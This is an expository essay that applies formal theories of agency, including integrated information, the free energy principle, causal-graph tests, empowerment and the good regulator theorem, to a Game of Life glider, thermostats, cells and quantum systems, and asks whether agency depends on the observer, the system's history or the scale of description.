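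In a frame that travels with the glider across an otherwise empty grid, each of the 16 states leads to a different next state. If all 16 are equally likely, A* is 4 bits, the maximum possible. If each of the 24 surrounding cells is instead live or dead at random, Beer's counts imply an A* of about 0.007 bits, because nearly every glider is gone after one step. The observer must also have found the glider before moving the frame with it. Biehl and colleagues criticised the 2014 version of the theory on related grounds. That version can assign different variables to the individual at different times, but the assignment must be the same for every possible history, and the glider would be elsewhere in another history.

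### Causality-based verdicts

Under integrated information theory, any distinction between a glider and its surroundings must come from the cells' current states, because the connections between cells are the same everywhere on the grid. In either form of the glider, flipping any one of the 22 cells changes the next state of at least one other. In an empty patch, flipping one cell affects no other, since a dead cell needs three live neighbours to come alive. Cutting off one cell's influence therefore changes nothing in an empty patch, so the patch's integrated information is 0 under the 2023 formula.

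The glider passes this first test, but its score could still be 0, and its 22 cells might not form a complex. To find out, one would have to examine the other cuts and compare the glider with every overlapping set of cells. The glider's own cells alone form more than 4 million sets. Under Mayner and colleagues' revision, every set of cells scores 0 because the Game of Life is deterministic, although a larger-scale description might score higher. Biehl and colleagues add that the theory identifies structures at single moments and has no rule for connecting them over time. The complexes at successive steps could consist of different cells, so identifying them as one glider would require such a rule.

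A lone glider has no semantic information about its environment under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. The grid around it is always empty, so the glider and its environment share no information, and scrambling changes nothing.

An experimenter could create semantic information by matching gliders to their surroundings. Suppose half the gliders are wedges in surroundings that keep them wedges, and the other half are rockets in surroundings that turn them onto another diagonal. All of them survive the next step. Each kind of surroundings destroys the other form, so assigning the surroundings at random would destroy half the gliders. The 1 bit that a glider's form shares with its surroundings is therefore semantic over one step. The gliders did nothing to acquire this bit, as with the stones that last only in the right valley.

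An experimenter could apply Kenton and colleagues' test by placing an obstacle far along the glider's path, so that travelling straight on leads to its destruction. The glider would set off in the same direction however often the experimenter repeated the trial. It responds to live cells that touch it, but the rule behind its response would stay the same if the response led to a different outcome. Like the toy mouse with a magnet, it is therefore not an agent by this test. If the glider did not form by chance but was launched at a target by a person, the glider and the person together would pass, because the person would have aimed it differently for a different target.

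### Interpretation and regulation

A glider responds deterministically to its surroundings, so by McGregor and colleagues' theorem it can count as an as-if agent, but so can anything else that behaves deterministically.

The regulator theorem of Virgo's team can be applied to a glider if x is the state of the glider, y is the rest of the grid as seen from the glider, and the good set contains every combination of x and y in which the glider still exists. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul show in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* how to use a glider's own organisation to derive the conditions under which it survives. An observer who adopts this good set therefore doesn't have to invent its limits, although the observer still decides to treat survival as success.

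The simplest regulating set for a lone glider pairs each of its four phases with an empty grid. The system never leaves this set, so the glider is a good regulator. The belief map assigns "the grid is empty" to every phase. This belief is true and never changes, so it is as trivial as the doorstop's belief.

A larger regulating set can make the belief depend on the phase. For example, a stray live cell might sit two rows above the middle of the top row of the 3-by-3 square that contains the glider's five live cells. The stray cell dies of isolation if the glider is the wedge of step 0, and the glider continues on an empty grid. If the glider is the rocket of step 1, the stray cell and the two live cells in the rocket's top row are all neighbours of the same dead cell, so that cell comes alive inside the boundary and the glider no longer exists.

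The observer can therefore add the stray cell to the regulating set for the wedge but not for the rocket.

| Phase | Surroundings in the regulating set | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 (wedge) | Empty, or one stray cell in that position | There may be a stray cell |
| Step 1 (rocket) | Empty | The grid is empty |
| Step 2 (wedge) | Empty | The grid is empty |
| Step 3 (rocket) | Empty | The grid is empty |

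From step 0, both possibilities lead to a rocket on an empty grid, so the belief at step 1 is correct. When the wedge from step 0 recurs, the belief becomes less definite, which the theorem allows. The observer could add more surroundings to the belief, but only those in which the glider survives forever. If all the live cells in the surroundings are among the 24 that touch the boundary, the wedge's belief can include at most 2,241 of the 16.8 million possibilities, according to Beer's counts.

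The glider's belief rules out so much because the observer left out the surroundings that would destroy the glider. The theorem applies only to gliders that start in the remaining surroundings. Unlike the detective, the glider did not rule anything out by observing. It doesn't search for safer surroundings either, so its model is closer to the doorstop's than to the detective's.

| Definition | Verdict on the glider | Published or derived | Assumption behind the verdict |
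|---|---|---|---|
| Autopoiesis | Self-producing, with a cognitive domain | Published by Beer, disputed | The dead cells around it form a real boundary |
| Complete local integration | No value for a glider yet; related patterns on a small grid pass a necessary condition | Published | All starting states are equally likely |
| Action as an alternative in the same surroundings | Acts, in a weak sense | Derived | The dead boundary cells belong to the glider |
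| Underdetermination by surroundings | Almost none in its normal cycle | Published | All surroundings are equally likely |
| Agents and devices | Device | Derived | The observer's devices include the rules of the game |
| Free energy principle | Steady-state version does not apply; the version for histories also fits empty patches | Derived | For histories, the two sides start out independent |
| Informational individual | Individual, with an A* of 4 bits | Derived | The frame moves with the glider and the grid is empty |
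| Integrated information | Undecided under the 2023 formula, 0 under the 2026 revision | Derived | Single cells are the units |
| Semantic information | None | Derived | The glider is alone on the grid |
| Mechanised causal graphs | Not an agent | Derived | The process that produced the glider is left out |
| Teleo-environments | As-if agent, like any deterministic system | Derived from a published theorem | Any goal and any believed environment are allowed |
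| Good regulator | Regulates its own existence, with a trivial or phase-dependent belief | Derived from a published theorem | Continued existence counts as success |

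## Whether agency depends on the observer, the system's history or the scale

Many of the verdicts on the glider depended on an assumption, such as whether the observer's frame moved with it. Researchers have disagreed about thermostats for much longer. As McGregor and colleagues recount, some computer scientists, including Russell and Norvig, count simple feedback devices such as thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas held that such devices at most behave like agents. Both sides agree on how a thermostat works, but they disagree on whether its status can depend on who is judging, how it came about and how much of its surroundings one includes.

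### The choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of four commitments made beforehand. One commitment is where to draw the system's boundary, which for a thermostat could enclose only the switch or the heater as well. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. They also cite a 2019 result by Jiang in which a learning program's best policy depends on where one draws the boundary.

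Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables. For example, when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall moves, but in a model that includes the ball and its operator, the movement originates with them. Whether the thermostat has a goal depends on a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones, such as a preference for simple goals. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. It adapts whenever the room cools if any change of output counts, but never adapts if only a change of rule counts.

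Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but their argument shows only that someone has to choose them. Some choices may still be better than others. Velocity also depends on a reference frame, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another and agree on the result, while nobody has such a rule for agency. Abel and colleagues present their case as philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

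The theories differ in how many choices they leave to the observer.

| Theory | Boundary | Variables | Goals | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen list | Chosen weights |
| Free energy principle | Calculated, often with several answers | Chosen | Staying in the usual states, or chosen preferences if the system plans | Taken from the steady state |
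| Informational individual | Chosen | Chosen, with a time step | None | Chosen for the possible states |
| Integrated information | Calculated | Smallest units chosen | None | Equal weights, by rule |
| Semantic information | Chosen | Chosen, with a period | Chosen measure of viability | Chosen starting distribution |
| Mechanised causal graphs | Calculated | Chosen | Calculated, if among the variables | Measured by experiment |
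| Interpretation as solving a POMDP | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen rewards | Chosen model |
| Good regulator | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen good set | None |

The observer chooses the variables in every row of the table, so even the causality-based theories depend partly on the observer. Semantic information requires as many choices as the comparison of agents and devices. Integrated information requires fewer, partly because it does not include goals. Mechanised causal graphs come closest to being independent of the observer, since experiments determine both the boundary and the goal once someone has chosen the variables.

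Abel and colleagues claim that one plausible set of variables can reveal an agent where another refutes its presence. They rely on *Discovering Agents*, but its thermometer example supports only a weaker claim. The algorithm finds a decision and a utility whichever variables the modeller includes, and the choice affects only which variables get those labels. Kenton and colleagues deny that the labels contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the graphs. If the graph includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the rule that turns a blueprint into a thermometer. Otherwise, it is the overall probability of each kind of thermometer. A modeller can make an agent disappear from a graph by leaving out everything its decisions affect, but this doesn't show that the agent is absent from the system.

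Some frames are also mistaken. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a system that cannot influence the outside schedule its surroundings follow. A modeller who treats the schedule as the system's own action will calculate that the system controls 1 bit of its surroundings, when the correct figure is 0. The modeller could redraw the boundary to include whatever sets the schedule, but would then be describing a different system.

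### Real patterns

Dennett's realist reply is that observers choose which patterns to look for but do not create them. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program printed the same five black bars in all of them, with different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. On this account, a picture contains a real pattern if some description of its dots is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone ever finds the description.

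At 25% noise, about 225 dots have the wrong colour. Naming each one would take about 10 bits, or 2,250 bits in all, which is much longer than the list. But an efficient code can specify the wrong dots in about 730 bits, so the bars are a real pattern even if nobody thinks of that code. At 50% noise, no description based on the bars is shorter than the list.

The account allows for differences between observers. Someone who saw the same dots written as hexadecimal digits would probably not notice the pattern, and creatures with other senses might find patterns that people miss. McAllister, in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, describes a pattern as an objective feature of data that becomes significant only when an observer picks it out. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, adds that human learning can be understood as extracting real patterns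 from sensory data. This might explain why people often agree about which things are agents without sharing a definition.

However, a real pattern need not be a pattern of beliefs and desires. Suppose someone records whether a thermostat is on or off in each of the 1,440 minutes of a day. Anyone who knows the room's temperatures can replace those 1,440 bits with the rule "on below the setting" and the setting, which takes 5 bits if there are 32 settings, so the pattern is real. But the goal "keep the room near the setting" also takes 5 bits for the setting, and it requires a model of what heating does, so compression gives no reason to prefer the goal to the rule.

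It also matters little that every deterministic system has some interpretation as an agent. Every object has mass, yet mass still separates heavy objects from light ones. Agency has no agreed scale like this, but McGregor and colleagues suspect that one might come from the study of bounded rationality, which concerns reasoning with limited memory or other resources.

A proof that all reasonable frames eventually agree would support the realist view. The example of the triangle moving right along a corridor shows what such a proof would have to assume. Suppose one observer uses four goals and the usual devices of Orseau and colleagues, and another gives a tenth of the device weight to the rule "always move right".

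| Moves to the right | Probability of agency without the rule | Probability of agency with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.024 |

The two observers disagree more as evidence accumulates. But every observer who gives the rule any weight at all will end up near 0, because the rule predicts each move with certainty, while the hypothesis of an agent with an unknown error rate never quite does. Observers can therefore agree in this case if they all have to consider the same simple rules. A proof that two frames can meet every reasonable requirement and still disagree forever would give Abel and colleagues the formal result they lack.

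Ohmura and colleagues hope to define agency without reference to an observer. They object that accounts based on the intentional stance do not explain how an action starts, and can give different results depending on the level of agency the observer assumes. They propose that agents have laws of their own at a coarser level than their parts. Experimental evidence of such laws would count against frame-dependence, as long as the choice of level did not itself depend on the observer.

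### Two identical thermostats

Suppose engineers build a thermostat, and lightning strikes a scrapyard and fuses some of the scrap into an exact physical copy of it. Both control similar rooms in the same way.

Most of the definitions do not distinguish the two thermostats, because they depend only on how a system works or behaves now. Both thermostats have the same integrated information, fit the same POMDPs and keep their rooms within the same good set. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes both, since neither maintains itself. Orseau and colleagues' method gives both the same probability of agency unless the observer assumes in advance that one is more likely to have goals, knowing that engineers build things for a purpose.

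Semantic information depends on a system's history through the correlations it leaves between the system and its environment. Engineers create such correlations when they send frost-proof thermostats to cold houses and damp-proof ones to wet houses, as erosion did between the stones and their valleys. Lightning would distribute the same kinds of thermostat at random, leaving no such correlation. The difference is between two populations of thermostats, so examining a single thermostat would not reveal it.

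Neither thermostat passes Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test on its own. The test distinguishes them only if the system tested includes the process that made the thermostat. The designed thermostat and its engineers then pass together, but the accidental thermostat and the lightning do not, because the lightning would have fused the same device regardless of what heaters did. Strictly speaking, this compares two different larger systems, because only one contains engineers.

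One reason to let origin count is that it provides a standard of failure. A loose wire breaks the designed thermostat, because its makers meant it to control the heater, but only changes the accidental copy, which was never supposed to do anything. Origin can also help with prediction. A manufacturer that learns of a new kind of heater may redesign its thermostats, whereas the lightning would not produce a different copy in response. Kenton and colleagues say that the notion of agency relevant to detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created the system.

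One objection is that a thermostat's origin makes no difference to what it can do. No test could distinguish two thermostats that differ only in origin, so if the records were lost, nobody could find out which was the agent. The objection is stronger for living things. A bacterium that formed by accident would still swim towards food and die without it, so it would have a norm of its own in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense. It would be strange to deny that it is an agent just because it has no ancestors. Anyone who includes origin in the definition must also decide how far back to go, since the thermostat's engineers have employers and an evolutionary history.

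It would be a mistake to expect an experiment on exact duplicates to settle this, because they respond alike to everything.

Evidence could support or undermine a weaker claim, that a system's origin is a useful guide to whether it is an agent when nobody can inspect its workings. Bellot and colleagues proved that a system's past choices may not reveal which internal model it has. If someone proved that knowing how a system came about narrows down the possible models when its behaviour does not, origin would be good evidence of agency, though still not part of what agency is.

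### A cell in an animal

The scale of the description matters even for a thermostat. If the switch responds only to the latest temperature, it has no internal loop, so its integrated information is 0. But the switch, the heater and the room form a causal loop, so together they could score above 0, which would make the room part of the candidate agent.

A cell in an animal is a harder case because the cell and the animal both plausibly count as agents. The exclusion rule of integrated information theory forbids overlapping agents. If the highest-scoring system in the animal is a region of its brain, a neuron in that region cannot be an agent but a liver cell outside it could be, even though both cells maintain themselves in much the same way.

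Under the free energy principle, a cell and the animal it belongs to can both be agents. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* describes how several agents can form a larger one. One condition is that they interact only through their blankets. The parts of their blankets that face the outside world become the group's blanket, and the parts that face other members become internal states of the group. In an animal, a skin cell's heat receptors would belong to the animal's boundary, while a liver cell's hormone receptors would belong to its interior. The aim is to let engineers build large systems out of small agents and use the same mathematics at every level.

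*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes a similar hierarchy of cells, tissues and organisms, in which the smaller units keep some problem-solving ability of their own. It also warns that nesting is only one possible statistical description and does not necessarily lead to wider agency.

One difficulty is that nested agents can be too easy to find. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents agents by probabilities and combines them by logarithmic pooling:

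p(x) ∝ Π pᵢ(x)^wᵢ

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability that subagent i assigns to outcome x, and wᵢ is the subagent's weight. According to a theorem in the paper, an agent can be split in this way into any number of distinct subagents. Suppose an animal assigns eating and sleeping a probability of ½ each. Two equally weighted subagents would produce this result if one assigned 0.8 to eating and 0.2 to sleeping, and the other did the reverse. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would also work. The theorem does not require anything inside the animal to correspond to either split, so a mathematical division into subagents is not evidence that they exist.

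Goals at different levels can also conflict. In the paper's example, a person's desire to sleep works against a group's productivity even though the person as a whole is aligned with the group. In an embryo, cells between the developing fingers die in response to signals. Such a cell fails by the norm of its own survival but succeeds by the norm of the animal's development. A theory that counts both the cell and the animal as agents has to specify which norm the cell is following.

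Jørgensen and colleagues test for collective agents by comparing a simpler model with a detailed one under interventions. Biologists could use a similar test to examine the restriction to one agent per region. They could change the signals that cells receive and check whether a model of the cells as agents and a model of the animal as one agent both predict what happens. If both succeeded across many interventions, the restriction would look unnecessary. A proof that overlapping agents must lead to contradictory causal claims would support the restriction.

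### Being an agent and exercising agency

Tsiokos distinguishes "agenthood" from "agency", which people often confuse in these disputes. A system has agenthood if it persists as a distinct thing with some means of acting, and it has agency if its choices make a difference to the world outside it.

Tsiokos tests for agenthood partly by calculating the viability kernel, the largest set of safe states from which the system can always afford an action that is certain to keep it in the set. Another test uses a coarse description that ignores some details. Let E(x) be the most likely description of the system a few steps after description x. The "idempotence defect" is the share of descriptions for which E(E(x)) differs from E(x), so a low defect indicates a stable object. The measure of agency is empowerment:

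empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

A is a sequence of actions the system is able to carry out, and Y is the resulting state of the outside world. A system with only one available action has an empowerment of 0, however much it moves.

The experiments used a simulated system that moves around a ring, spends a limited budget and can repair internal damage.

| Version | Viable states | Empowerment in bits | Idempotence defect |
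|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64 | 1.661 | 0.333 |
| A move's effect does not depend on when it happens | 64 | 1.122 | 0.333 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.153 | 0.333 |
| Actions cost nothing | 64 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment can fall while the number of viable states stays the same, which supports the distinction. The last row is weaker evidence that agency depends on agenthood, because Tsiokos sets empowerment to 0 by convention when no state is viable. The defect is also hard to interpret. Allowing repair lowered it from 1 to 0 in a separate test, but in the table, the version without repair has a perfect score even though it cannot persist.

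A thermostat that can leave a room either warm or cold has up to 1 bit of empowerment. A thermostat that has a failed sensor and never turns the heater off also has up to 1 bit if its switch still works, because empowerment depends on what the available actions could achieve, not on which ones the system takes. Tsiokos accepts that an agent with high empowerment can be aimless. The results also depend on what observers count as safe, what they count as outside and which period they consider relevant. Observers still have to make these choices, although the distinction clarifies them.

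### Agents that compare options

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require much more of an agent. It must be able to build a model of the world, use the model to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet costs 10, so the expected utility of walking is

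0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. A thermostat does not qualify, because it responds to the temperature without comparing anything. Russell and Norvig call it a simple reflex agent and rank it below a robot taxi that weighs possible routes by time, cost and comfort. Adlam and colleagues' definition fits the taxi but would exclude the glider, the doorstop and probably the bacterium.

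One objection is that a system could choose well without deliberating, by looking up the best action in a stored table. Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table is practical only in simple environments. A thermostat needs two entries, but a system that has to respond to every combination of 20 yes-or-no features needs more than a million (2²⁰). They also cite Richens and colleagues' proof about world models, but it does not show that agents use those models to compare options. Similarly, they cite a 2017 psychology study in which people had a stronger sense of agency when different actions led to different outcomes, but a sense of agency is not the same as agency itself.

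Adlam and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only correct concept, and they accept that ordinary systems can deliberate to a greater or lesser degree. They find a sharper line in purely quantum systems. Comparing actions requires a copy of the model for each one, and the no-cloning theorem rules out a device that perfectly copies every unknown quantum state. A device that copies the states 0 and 1 would turn the combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

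a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

whereas two real copies would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These are the same only if a or b is 0. Adlam and colleagues also prove that even with unlimited copies from the environment, no quantum operation can always select and perform the better of two actions. A purely quantum system could therefore carry out a single fixed response but could not deliberate reliably.

If agency requires deliberation, a system's origin does not matter, since an accidental copy of a person would compare options just as the original does. Researchers could test for deliberation by altering a system's internal estimate of one option and checking whether its choice changes while its estimates of the other options stay the same. A proof that no system of limited size can handle many unfamiliar goals without comparing options would strengthen the case for requiring deliberation of versatile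 agents. It would not rule out bacteria as agents, since they can stay alive without handling unfamiliar goals.
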